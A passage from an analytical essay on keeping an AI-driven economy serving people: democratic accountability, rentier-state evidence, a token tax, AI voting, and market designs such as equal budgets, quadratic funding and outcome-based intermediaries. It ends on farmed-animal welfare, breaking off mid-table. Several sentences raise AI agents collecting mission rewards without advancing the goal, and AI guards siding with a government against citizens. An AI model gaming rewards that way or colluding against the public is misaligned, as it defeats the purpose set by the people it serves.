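People who have lost their jobs and own no shares can still vote. In a working democracy, they could elect a government that taxed the owners of AI, supported everyone else and restricted harmful products. The main doubt is whether governments would keep answering to voters whose work and taxes they no longer needed.

*Liberalism Forever* (2026), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, makes the fullest case that democratic governments would hold an AI-run economy to human welfare. They define liberalism as markets under democratic government, and they think this combination would remain the best available even after AI had transformed the economy. They expect its institutions to need updating, "perhaps radically", but not replacing.

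### Why Marx's forecast failed

Goldstein and Salib compare today's forecasts of human exclusion with Karl Marx's forecasts. Marx saw industrial capitalism pushing wages down and concentrating capital and power. He projected these trends forward, predicted a crisis and called for a different system. Instead, wages rose far above their level in his time, inequality fell and political power spread. Goldstein and Salib think he overlooked how liberal societies would respond. Property rights and freedom of contract kept industry growing, and voters used democracy to build welfare states.

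The response was slow, however. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Position* that real wages stagnated between about 1790 and 1830 while output per worker rose rapidly. Workers also had power that AI could take away. Factories could not run without them, and the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that the advanced economies built welfare states to stave off socialist revolutions.

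### What markets would still do

Goldstein and Salib argue that markets would continue to gather information, allocate goods and reward innovation. An AI planner could process far more data than Soviet officials, but some of the information it needs would not exist without a market. A commuter may not know what a quieter train is worth to her until she has to choose between two tickets at different prices. This argument assumes that the choice is her own, which is less certain once AI influences her purchases or makes them for her.

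Their argument about allocation relies on the welfare theorems, so they examine four market failures that could get worse in the far future.

| Market failure | The worry | Goldstein and Salib's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Whoever claims a resource first, for example in space, could keep it forever | Trade moves resources to better users, high prices encourage substitutes, and governments can break up monopolies |
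| Externalities | A larger population means that more people could suffer from each harm | Most harms are local, and AI could help governments measure and tax them |
| Transaction costs | Deals fail when they cost too much to arrange or check | AI should make it cheaper to verify quality, detect fraud and enforce contracts |
| Short-sightedness | Investors care little about the distant future | People or AI systems that expect to live for millennia would care more |

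Lower transaction costs could also reduce externalities. Suppose a data center's noise does 300 dollars of harm to a neighbour, and quieter fans would cost 200. A deal to install them would gain the two sides 100 dollars in total, so it isn't worth making if negotiating costs 150 dollars, but it is if AI agents can negotiate for 5. But if the law allows the noise, the neighbour has to pay for the fans, and the noise continues if she can't afford them. Goldstein and Salib accept that efficiency and welfare can differ in this way, and rely on governments to redistribute.

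### Five arguments for democracy

They expect only their argument from knowledge to weaken. If 101 people each have a 55 per cent chance of identifying the better of two policies and vote independently, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. But pooling votes adds less once technology makes individual predictions very accurate.

Their argument about public goods should hold up better, because it works even if nobody has a job. Leaders want to stay in power, so what they spend money on depends on how many supporters they need. Suppose a country has 10 million voters and its leader has $100 million to spend. A dictator who needs only 1,000 generals and officials can give each of them $100,000. An elected leader needs just over 5 million votes, so she could give each supporter only about $20. She would do better to spend the money on clean water worth $50 to every resident.

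The argument about commitment comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In their model, the rich promise to share their wealth when a revolution looks likely, but the poor expect them to break the promise once the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because voters then set the taxes and the vote is hard to take away.

If AI police made revolution hopeless, the rich would have no reason to make such promises. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology might also give ordinary citizens powerful weapons, and that the AI systems guarding a government might want a share of the wealth. Neither possibility is very reassuring, because weapons that let ordinary citizens threaten a government would endanger everyone, and a government could make a deal with its AI guards that left people out.

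Democracy also corrects errors. Voters don't have to know the best policy, as long as they can tell that things are going badly and remove the people in charge. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more as the future becomes harder to predict. But voters may not notice when things are going badly. In Anthropic's trading experiment, people with weaker agents did not notice they were getting worse deals. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

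Finally, democracy helps groups with different values to compromise. Goldstein and Salib expect an even wider range of values in a society that includes AI systems and enhanced humans.

### Would governments still need their citizens?

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the right to vote would be enough. They argue that governments heed citizens partly because citizens can withhold the taxes, work and military service that governments need. Officials can resign, for example, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that got its money, administration and armed force from AI would have less to fear from ignoring people.

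Goldstein and Salib dispute the point about money. They argue that a state that taxed AI would still depend on its citizen owners, who could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production, much as workers strike now. But that gives power to owners, and most people may own almost nothing. Goldstein and Salib answer that redistribution would spread ownership. They add that if a single company owned all the AI labor, voters could easily get the government to seize or heavily regulate it, since many would gain and few would lose.

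These replies don't support each other well. A government that could easily seize the AI systems would not depend on their owners' cooperation. Ownership would spread only if the government had already chosen to redistribute, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt it would do. So the case for optimism depends mainly on citizens' votes.

Votes could still be powerful, because mass unemployment would create a majority for redistribution. As Goldstein and Salib put it, "voters do not want to starve". Enough redistribution would also keep firms working for people. If people received only 10 of every 100 dollars of income, a tax that moved another 50 dollars to them would make them the main customers again. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence voters and governments before such redistribution happens. Goldstein and Salib point out that liberal societies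 have long kept high tax rates on top earners despite the political influence of the rich.

They say less about officials and soldiers. Carvalho thinks that once production and military power no longer depend on the size of the population, elites will have reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income. He also warns that a few AI companies could punish a country by cutting off software it relies on. He describes this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic, and proposes strong competition policy and changes to political institutions to prevent it.

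An election changes the government only if officials and the armed forces accept the result. If AI systems did those jobs, that change would depend largely on whether they obeyed the law or whoever was in office.

### Evidence from oil states

Countries that depend on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a partial test because oil can fund a government without much help from its citizens. In theory, a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low, which weakens demands for a say in government, and can also buy supporters and pay for repression.

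Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged this theory with data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. They concluded that 45 of the 53 countries that relied on resources had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and found that the pattern changed around 1980. No country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the profits from developing countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or negotiated better terms. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. Many oil states became more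 democratic, as Haber and Menaldo observed, but they progressed much less than countries without oil.

The effect seems largely confined to countries that are not already democratic. Wiens, Poast and Clark's *The Political Resource Curse*, which studied 166 countries between 1816 and 2006, found that greater dependence on resources made dictatorships less likely to become democracies but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* describes a similar result from a study of 1,255 leaders, in which oil discoveries helped leaders stay in power only where democracy was weak. Scholars still disagree about whether there is a general "resource curse", but Schmoll and Swenson's *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* finds substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule.

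Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. As Wiens and colleagues note, it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, so its citizens could monitor how the government used the money. Democracies that develop AI start from the same position. An authoritarian government with large revenues from AI would be more likely to resemble the oil states that stayed authoritarian.

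Goldstein and Salib also object to comparing AI with oil. They cite the economist Hazem Beblawi, whose account of rentier states applies to income from abroad that only a small part of the population helps to earn. AI could instead produce goods at home, and many citizens could own it. But a country whose AI companies sold their services worldwide would also get much of its income from abroad, and a few people might own those companies.

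The larger difference is that oil replaces only one of the things governments need from people.

| What the government needs | Norway | An AI-run economy |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Oil revenue, as well as taxes on people's work and spending | Mostly taxes on AI companies and their owners |
| Officials, teachers and nurses | People | Could be mostly AI |
| Soldiers and police | People | Could be mostly AI |
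| Votes | People | People, unless AI systems can vote |

Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large income that does not come from its citizens' work. No country has yet tested what happens when the government also doesn't need its citizens' labor or military service.

Oil fields cannot move abroad, either. AI companies and data centers can, so a government may find them harder to tax.

### A tax on AI output

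In March 2026, Irwin and colleagues proposed a token tax meant to address this problem. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes and produces, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. Under a 10 per cent tax, a company that billed a household 50 dollars for an AI tutor would owe the government 5 dollars. The tax would exempt use by other businesses, to avoid discouraging investment, and AI companies with revenue below a set threshold.

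The cloud company that runs the model would check how many tokens customers had used. If it could not get a reliable count, the government would charge for the average number that a model of that type uses, a method modelled on how Norway taxes oil. As a last resort, the law would make the AI company show auditors how the model had produced its answers. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that only the audits would work today, because the other two methods have unsolved technical problems.

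A company could try to pay less tax by counting the same text as fewer tokens, hiding the model's reasoning tokens, or secretly running a cheaper model than the one it sold. A firm could also avoid the tax by running a freely available model on its own computers, where no cloud company would count the tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest research on an international register of advanced chips to catch such firms.

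They prefer a tax on tokens to a tax on computing operations because efficiency gains would erode a tax on operations. If a company found a way to write the same website with half the operations, it would pay half the tax, while the number of tokens would stay the same. But their token tax is a percentage of the price, so if competition cut the price of the website from 1 dollar to 10 cents, the tax would fall from 10 cents to 1 cent. Growiec and colleagues found that taxes on AI software would bring in a shrinking share of income, which points to the same weakness.

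The exemption for businesses creates a bigger gap. Irwin and colleagues designed the tax for an economy in which people are still the main consumers, and set aside the case where AI also does much of the consuming. A closed production loop, in which businesses sell only to each other, would pay no token tax however large it grew. The tax could help support people who had lost their jobs, but it would give them no share of what the loop produced.

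Competition between countries would be less of a problem for a token tax than for most taxes on AI, because the tax depends on where the customer is. Argentina could tax tokens sold to Argentines even if the company and its data centers were in the United States. Companies might still move their headquarters or research to countries with lower taxes, and they would probably pass some of the cost on to customers through higher prices.

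Political pressure may be harder to withstand. The United States threatened tariffs on European countries that refused to withdraw their taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, and point out that the European Union passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition.

### Votes for copies

Goldstein and Salib think democracy would need new rules if AI systems could vote. A company could create millions of AI systems with the same political views, so elections would go to whoever could afford the most computing power. The two suggest denying the vote to AI systems that merely serve a particular person, because their votes would duplicate that person's. For AI systems with preferences of their own, the law could limit how fast they reproduce, require random variation in their political views, or cap their combined share of the vote.

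A cap on AI votes would not be enough alone. In a country with 50 million human voters, limiting AI systems to 20 per cent of the total vote would give them the weight of 12.5 million people. If one company had made four-fifths of the AI voters, its copies would have the weight of 10 million people, and other companies would have a reason to make more copies too.

Goldstein and Salib would put many of these rules in the constitution so that an ordinary majority could not repeal them. But such rules limit only formal voting by AI systems, which can still influence human voters.

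### The November 2026 dispute

People might also give up decisions voluntarily. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people at Anthropic think humanity should let superintelligent AI make some of its decisions. They reason that once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it do so would be irrational or even unethical.

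Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". His 2024 essay described a possible economy in which AI systems decide what to reward in people and distribute resources accordingly, perhaps on principles derived from human values.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Castro reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

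Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He, too, called handing government to AI "a terrible idea", but distinguished it from letting AI drive a car or design a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He did not address his earlier remarks (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*).

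All three executives say they oppose government by AI. But in an economy, governing is hard to separate from doing a task. A bank that lets AI approve its loans has delegated a task, but if every bank does so, AI largely decides which industries grow and which towns get new jobs. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, many such decisions hand control to AI without anyone having to propose it.

Amodei said that some uses of AI might have to slow down or stop so that people could adapt to job losses, and that AI's freedom to build more powerful AI might need limits. A company that accepted such limits alone could lose business to its rivals, so governments would probably have to impose them on all companies.

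## How do market designs differ in whose interests they serve?

To keep markets serving people, a government could change the rules of exchange as well as tax or restrict companies. Market design is the choice of who may trade, with what budget, in what goods and on what terms. Different rules can send the same resources to different users, even if nobody's needs or wishes change.

### One plant and two buyers

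Suppose a chemical plant has time for one production run. It can make medicine for 100 patients, who can pay 1 dollar each, or coolant for an AI firm's data centers. The firm has ten human owners and would pay up to 500 dollars. Both runs cost the plant the same.

In an ordinary auction, the patients can bid no more than 100 dollars, so the firm gets the run for slightly more than that. The result is Pareto efficient, because the patients can't offer the firm enough to give up the run. It depends on what each side can pay, not on how ill the patients are.

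### Equal budgets for people

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought an auction could be fair if everyone started with the same budget. In his 1981 thought experiment, summarised in Pomona College's *Dworkin’s Auction* (2022), people bid for the resources of a desert island where nobody owns anything. According to *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, the bidding continues, with ever smaller lots, until the market clears and nobody wants to repeat the auction. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if nobody would swap their share for anyone else's. People pay more for things that others also want, so a tiny apartment in Manhattan might cost as much as a large ranch in Wyoming.

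Economists call this outcome a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. *Matching Markets* (2021) explains that no one envies anyone else's share because everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, so each person could have bought any other share instead.

Now suppose the plant has to sell its production run for tokens, and the government issues 10 tokens to every person and none to companies. The firm's ten owners can bid at most 100 tokens for coolant. The 100 patients have 1,000 tokens, so they can win by bidding slightly more than 1 token each and keep the rest for other things.

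The firm can still earn tokens by selling to people. If 400 customers paid it 1 token each for medical advice, it could bid 500 with its owners' help, and each patient would have to bid more than 5. The coolant would then have a claim on the plant because people wanted what it helped to produce. A closed production loop would earn no tokens, since it sells nothing to people. (The government could also issue tokens on behalf of animals or AI systems, which would change whose interests the auction served.)

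Equal budgets do not make people equally well off. A patient who spends half her tokens on treatment would swap places with a healthy neighbour. Dworkin responded by asking what insurance people would have bought if they hadn't known whether they would be born with an illness. If one person in ten has an illness that costs 5 tokens to treat, taxing everybody half a token covers the treatment. Pomona College notes the possible objections that nobody actually chose this insurance and that the average policy might not meet a disabled person's needs.

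Another problem is that some goods come only in large units. If two people with 10 tokens each want the last place on a course, both can afford it at 10 tokens or less, and neither can at a higher price. In 2011, the economist Eric Budish found an approximate solution that makes budgets slightly unequal, so that a price can exclude one bidder but not the other. *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium* (Othman, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2013) reports that business schools use this approach to assign students to classes, and proves that finding such an assignment is computationally hard in general. *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (2023) reports that an algorithm does it well enough in practice.

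The harder problem is political. The plant's owner would rather have 500 dollars than a few hundred tokens, so the rule works only if the public owns the plant or the law makes it accept tokens. The law would also have to stop people from selling their tokens. Otherwise, the firm could offer each patient almost 5 dollars for hers. Someone with a mild illness might gladly accept, but so might someone seriously ill who was behind on her rent.

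### Separate markets for AI agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, adapts Dworkin's auction to markets in which AI agents trade on people's behalf. Each user would receive the same amount of a special currency, regardless of wealth, and the user's agent would bid with it for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority in a queue.

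However, equal budgets would not make the agents equally good at bidding. Tomašev and colleagues accept that more capable agents could get more for the same money, as the stronger agents did in Anthropic's trading experiment. People who had no agent or didn't want one would need another way to take part.

"Virtual Agent Economies" uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets where AI agents trade with one another. The sandbox's "permeability" is how much it and the outside economy can affect each other. A completely sealed sandbox would be useless to people, while a completely open one would amount to AI agents taking part in the ordinary economy. The paper predicts that an open one will emerge by default. A crash among the agents could then spread to the outside economy. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices.

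A special currency with limits on exchange would make the boundary less permeable and could also protect people from being outbid. If the AI firm earned its money in agent currency and could convert only 90 dollars' worth a month, it couldn't outbid the patients' 100 dollars. Similar limits could apply to land and energy, which people lose in Kulveit and colleagues' worst case.

But the firm and the plant would both have a reason to evade the limit. The firm would pay up to 500 dollars and the patients can pay only 100, so a secret deal would give the firm and the plant 400 dollars to share. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that no single actor can control permeability, because it depends on what everyone does. A country that enforced strict limits might also lose business to one that didn't.

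Tomašev and colleagues also suggest steering agents through "mission economies", which reward progress towards a public goal such as slowing climate change. The plant might then make medicine because the government had chosen public health as a mission. Critics of earlier mission policies object that governments favour particular industries and that progress on one goal can harm another. AI agents might also learn to collect the rewards without advancing the goal. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend starting with small trials, such as managing the electricity grid of a university campus.

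### A subsidy that grows with the number of supporters

A subsidy can make medicine the more profitable choice, so nobody has to force the plant to make it. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed a subsidy that depends on how many people support a project as well as how much they give. Under this method, now usually called quadratic funding, a project that receives gifts *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on gets a total of

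(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

One gift of 100 dollars earns the project 100 dollars, so it attracts no subsidy. If a hundred patients each give 1 dollar, the medicine gets 100², or 10,000 dollars, which beats the firm's 500. A government or philanthropist has to supply the other 9,900.

The formula is meant to solve the free-rider problem, in which people leave others to pay for something that benefits them all. Suppose the run costs as much for one patient as for a hundred, so every gift helps everyone. Without a subsidy, each patient stops giving once another dollar of funding is worth less than a dollar to her, even if that dollar is worth far more to the group.

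Under the formula, when all 100 patients have given the same amount, one more dollar from any of them raises the funding by about 100 dollars. Each patient therefore keeps giving until an extra dollar of funding is worth only 1 cent to her. That extra dollar is then worth 1 dollar to the 100 patients together, which is what it costs.

A fund with less money can pay part of the match. The medicine needs just over 400 dollars, about 4 per cent of the full match, on top of the patients' gifts to beat the coolant.

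How much the patients can give still matters. Buterin and colleagues assume that some other policy has already distributed basic resources fairly. If the patients could give only 4 cents each, the full match would bring their total to just 400 dollars, and the plant would make coolant. A large group can make up for much of its members' poverty, but people with nothing to give have no influence.

### How to fake a crowd

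The AI firm could also defeat the formula by pretending to be many people. If it split its 500 dollars into 20-dollar donations from 25 fake donors, the coolant would get 12,500 dollars, mostly from a fund intended to help people.

*Concave is the New Linear* (2026) estimates how much money an attacker would need to take over votes in several online organisations using fake accounts. When voting power is proportional to the money in each account, splitting the money among several accounts gains nothing. When voting power depends on the square root of that money, an attacker could match all the honest votes at Uniswap, one of the organisations, with about 75,000 dollars, roughly 4,000 times less than under proportional voting. The estimate assumes that honest voters don't react, but the difference is so large that their reaction might not matter much.

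Any rule that counts people needs a way to check that they are real and distinct. Tomašev and colleagues describe two methods of "proof of personhood". One relies on connections to people the system has already verified, and the other scans each person's iris.

Such checks would not stop real people from backing each other's projects to collect the subsidy. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) analyses the simplest case. Suppose two people each have a project and $100. If each funds only their own, both projects get $100. If each gives $50 to both projects, each project gets (√50 + √50)², or $200, so they double their money without creating any extra benefit.

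Honest generosity can also distort the result. In *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) study Gitcoin, a platform that has used quadratic funding since 2018, mainly for open-source software. They show mathematically that the formula gives a project too much money if donors care about one another, because it already adds money to correct for selfishness. In the plant's case, 200 admirers of the AI firm could give a dollar each and the coolant would receive 40,000 dollars, even if none of them benefited from it.

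Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who managed funding rounds at Gitcoin, and six complained that the funding formula favoured the most popular projects. The researchers designed a replacement that accounts for connections between donors. Gitcoin's rounds have mostly switched to the new formula, which has distributed just over $4 million. The new formula did better in the interviews and simulations, but its designers also carried out the evaluation.

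### Paying for measured benefit

All these rules reward the plant for selling medicine, whether or not the medicine works. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* (2025) proposes paying suppliers according to how much buyers benefit. A market intermediary, an AI agent representing many buyers, would negotiate with suppliers and make these payments.

The institute argues that sellers now charge for things that are easy to measure, such as hours or subscriptions, because measuring the benefit would cost too much. Sellers also know more about their products than buyers do. Giving each buyer a personal AI agent would not be enough, because a large company has no reason to negotiate special terms with a customer worth 20 dollars, though it might with an intermediary representing a million of them.

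For the plant, the process could work like this:

1. The intermediary asks the patients what they want from treatment. Some may care most about returning to work, and others about avoiding side effects.
2. It groups patients with similar needs and looks for suppliers that could help them.
3. It offers contracts in which the payment depends on the results.
4. It chooses a supplier by its bid, its confidence and its past performance.
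5. It arranges finance or insurance, so that the plant can pay its bills while it waits for the results.
6. It checks how the patients are doing and pays the plant accordingly.

However, pooling the patients' money does not increase it. The intermediary would have only 100 dollars to spend, so the plant would still make coolant. Paying for benefit can improve what people get for their money, but it cannot by itself restore the influence they lose when their wages disappear.

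Suppose instead that a public fund gives 1,000 dollars to the intermediary, which offers the plant 10 dollars for each patient who recovers. The plant's choice now depends on how well the medicine works. If it expects 80 recoveries, it can expect 800 dollars, so it makes the medicine. If it expects only 40, it makes coolant.

A supplier's choice of contract can also reveal what it knows. The institute suggests that confident suppliers would accept a lower minimum payment in return for a higher maximum. The intermediary might offer a safer contract that pays $4 for each patient treated and $3 more for each recovery.

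| Patients who recover | Payment under the risky contract | Payment under the safer contract |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $400 | $520 |
| 57 | $570 | $571 |
| 80 | $800 | $640 |

A profit-maximizing plant would choose the risky contract only if it expected at least 58 recoveries. The drawback of the safer contract is that it pays the plant partly for treatments that fail, so a plant that expected 40 recoveries would now make the medicine instead of coolant.

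Some industries already use contracts based on results. Airlines can buy engine maintenance by the flight hour, some insurers pay health providers according to patients' health, and cloud companies promise a certain amount of uptime. Both sides can measure these results fairly cheaply. The institute expects AI to extend such contracts to less tangible benefits, such as whether an AI assistant improves its users' lives.

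### How would an intermediary measure a good life?

The institute's easiest method is to have people keep a profile of what gives their lives meaning, what is missing, and what has helped. An AI interviewer would check in with them repeatedly. The institute expects AI to eventually infer much of this.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose "thick models of value", which would record why something matters to a person and how it fits with their other values. They would not rely on purchases to learn what people value, because purchases can reflect an impulse, an addiction or pressure from others.

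In one method, researchers ask people about difficult decisions and look for what they pay attention to when deciding. Some people who first cited the Bible when asked about abortion turned out to care about whether a girl could consult a trusted mentor. The researchers then asked participants which values seemed wiser in a given situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent considered the process and its outcome fair, even if their own value did not win.

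That result supports using the method to choose principles for a chatbot, but it does not show that AI can measure how much a medicine, a friendship or a holiday improved somebody's life. Paying suppliers would require that measurement, and they would have money at stake in the result.

The most obvious way to cheat is to buy false reports. If a reported recovery is worth $10 to the plant, it can offer a patient $3 to say she feels well, and both gain. The institute acknowledges this danger, citing car repair shops that bribe customers for good reviews. Medical tests would catch some false reports of recovery, but no equivalent test exists for reports of a meaningful life.

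Other tactics don't involve lying. The plant could seek out patients who were likely to recover anyway. If 30 of the 80 would have got better without treatment, the fund would pay 300 dollars for recoveries the medicine didn't cause. To avoid this, the intermediary would have to compare the patients with similar people who didn't get the medicine. A supplier could also lower people's expectations or change their tastes, as the bottled-water company did with Maria. Those people would then sincerely report that they were satisfied.

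The institute's proposal could also be unfair to suppliers. One reader pointed out that a gym cannot control whether its members turn up, exercise properly or look after themselves at home. If the gym's income depended on their health, it would have to charge for the risk or turn away people who seemed unlikely to improve.

### Who would check the intermediary?

An intermediary that acted for millions of people would know a lot about their lives and decide which companies got their money. It could ruin a supplier or push its members towards a particular way of living by changing how it scored benefit. The institute criticises regulation and redistribution for centralising power, but a successful intermediary would centralise it too.

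The institute proposes that intermediaries be audited nonprofits that publish their assessment methods, with several competing in each market. These safeguards would help with obvious fraud. Competition would help less if people couldn't tell a good intermediary from a bad one, as happened with the agents in Anthropic's experiment. Publishing the methods would also let suppliers see what to manipulate.

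The Meaning Alignment Institute already faces some tension over profit. On its fundraising page, *AI driven market alternatives for a post AGI world*, the institute's Oliver Klingefjord said it planned a for-profit spin-off. He argued that companies are much better than research organisations at putting ideas into practice, but he wanted to avoid bad incentives.

### The trial with 200 people

The institute planned to test an early version on 200 people in the summer of 2025. The test would focus on social life because the institute thought it could interview participants and organise suitable events fairly easily. An AI system would find out what participants lacked, then direct money to the organisers and venues of activities that might help.

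The institute budgeted 20,000 dollars for the AI to allocate, or 100 dollars per participant, and intended to compare the results with participants' ordinary spending. It would first try the system on groups of 12 to 20 people.

By August 2025, the project had become a friendship app, and the Meaning Alignment Institute was looking for volunteers to test it. The institute's *Looking for testers for a Social App* describes an AI that asks users what would be meaningful to do with a friend and suggests small activities. The institute planned to add contracts with suppliers once this worked well. It does not appear to have published results from the 200-person trial, so the claim that an intermediary can beat ordinary spending remains untested.

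Even a successful trial would show little about how people might game the system. The institute acknowledged that 200 participants would not include the dishonest or opportunistic people who might ruin the system on a larger scale. A better test would last long enough for suppliers to learn how the scoring worked, and would reward them for trying to beat it.

### A tax on activity detached from people

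Edelman and colleagues also suggest a higher tax on "human-detached" activity, such as financial speculation in which one side gains only what the other loses, and on "human-antagonistic" activity, such as selling addictive products. They do not give a rate or explain how the tax would work, beyond saying that their models of value would identify which transactions served people.

Such a tax could fill a gap in Irwin and colleagues' token tax, which exempts sales to businesses. If the coolant counted as human-detached, a tax of just over 80 per cent would leave the plant with less than 100 dollars from the firm, so the plant would make medicine instead.

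A lower tax rate could work if the revenue went to the patients. Suppose there are two such plants, and the firm would pay each 500 dollars for coolant. At a rate of 41 per cent, the first plant makes coolant and pays 205 dollars in tax. The patients can now offer the second plant 305 dollars, which is more than the 295 it would keep from selling coolant, so it serves them instead of the firm.

Deciding what counts as detached is difficult. The coolant might cool a data center that designs new medicines, one that trades shares with other AI systems, or both. A firm could try to avoid the tax by adding a few human customers at the end of its supply chain. The authorities would have to trace each product to its final use, which is hard when a hundred companies separate a mine from its final customers.

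### Replacing prices with needs

In February 2026, O'Neill and colleagues proposed going further than changing the rules of markets, to a "post-growth" economy that would aim to meet everyone's needs within environmental limits. Its guiding principle is "satisficing", or reaching several necessary thresholds at once without pushing any single aim to an extreme. In such an economy, the plant would first make enough medicine for all 100 patients, then make coolant if it had capacity left and the data centers stayed within their limits.

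Some of the proposals could work alongside markets. Governments could cap the energy that data centers use, which might lower what the AI firm would pay for coolant. If its bid fell to 50 dollars, the patients would win even an ordinary auction. O'Neill and colleagues would also guarantee people jobs in areas such as mental health and environmental restoration. They would turn the main AI laboratories into not-for-profit organisations under collective ownership, and favour AI tools over agents that act on their own.

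O'Neill and colleagues think artificial general intelligence might let societies distribute resources by need instead of price, mainly through universal public services. AI would work out what people needed and offer several plans, which citizens would discuss and vote on. They expect the objection that central planning requires too much calculation, and answer that advanced AI might be able to do it.

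A market economist could reply that calculation is only part of the problem. Goldstein and Salib argue that some information doesn't exist until people have to choose between things at different prices. Prices also discourage exaggeration. If the plant's run were free to whoever needed it most, every user would have a reason to call its need urgent, and the planner would have to investigate each claim. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue for markets of AI agents because the preferences of large populations are too complex for any single coordinator to handle. They cite a traffic study in which the best overall result required competition between separate planners, though the study covered one specific problem.

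The reply is strongest for the many different goods that factories buy from each other and for things people want for personal reasons. It is weaker for the medicine, because doctors can find out who is ill, while a price would mostly reflect who has money. Many countries already provide healthcare partly according to need and leave most other production to markets. An economy could extend that approach to more essentials without planning everything.

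Central planning would also make the problem of power worse. In a market, people who distrusted one intermediary could move to another, but a single planner would have no competitors. People would depend on AI to learn of the planner's mistakes and on voting to correct them.

The table compares the rules for the single plant.

| Rule | What the plant makes | Whose interests count | What someone has to measure | How to game it |
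|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction | Coolant | Buyers, in proportion to what they can pay | Bids | Agree with rival bidders to keep prices low |
| Equal budgets for people | Medicine | Everyone who receives a budget | Who is a real, distinct person | Create fake people, buy others' tokens or use a better bidding agent |
| Matched subsidy | Medicine, if a fund adds just over $400 | People who can give, with extra influence for large groups | How many distinct people gave, and how much | Create fake donors or back each other's projects |
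| Payment for benefit | Medicine, if a fund pays $10 per recovery and the plant expects more than 50 | People whose benefit the intermediary measures | How much better off the product made them | Bribe patients, select easy cases or lower expectations |
| Tax on detached activity | Medicine, if the rate is just over 80% and the revenue goes elsewhere | Buyers, with an advantage for products that serve people | Whether a product ultimately serves people | Add a few human customers to the supply chain |
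| Distribution by need | Medicine | Everyone whose needs the planner recognises | Needs, resources and environmental limits | Exaggerate needs or influence the planner |

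## Can a market protect beings that cannot trade?

A hen has no wealth or income, so in Negishi's terms her welfare weight is zero. Her living conditions affect prices only if people pay for better ones or the law requires them. Most market designs that would protect poor people would not help her, because they give budgets and subsidies only to humans.

Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data, puts the number of land animals slaughtered in 2024 at 87.9 billion, most of them chickens. The number rose by 1.85 per cent in a year, about twice as fast as the human population. Estimates for smaller animals are much rougher. The fish figure in the table comes from *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023), and the shrimp and insect figures come from the research organisation Rethink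 Priorities.

| Farmed animals | Killed in a year | Range of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Land animals (2024) | 88 billion | Official count |
| Fish (2019) | 124 billion | 78 to 171 billion |
| Shrimp | 440 billion | 300 to 620 billion |
| Black soldier flies and mealworms | 472 billion | 51 billion to 2.6 trillion |

Scientists now widely accept that fish are sentient, but are much less sure about shrimp and insects. If insects are sentient, they may soon make up most of the farmed animals whose welfare counts. Rethink Priorities forecasts that farms could kill almost 6 trillion animals in 2033, mostly insects, though the total depends heavily on whether insect farming becomes profitable.

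### Why a profitable barn holds unhappy hens

Farmers often say that they can't make money unless their animals are well. Lusk and Norwood's *Animal Welfare Economics* (2011) tests this claim with a hypothetical barn of fixed size. It assumes that a hen's welfare and her egg-laying rise and fall almost exactly together as her space changes. An egg sells for 10 cents, and a hen costs 1 dollar a year to keep. The table is based on the paper's formulas.

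| What the farmer maximises | Hens in the barn | Space per hen (square inches) | Eggs per hen | Welfare per hen, compared with the best possible | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hen's welfare | 298,000 | About 170 | 345 | 100% | $10.0 million |
| Eggs per hen | 333,000 | 150 | 350 | 99% | $11.3 million |
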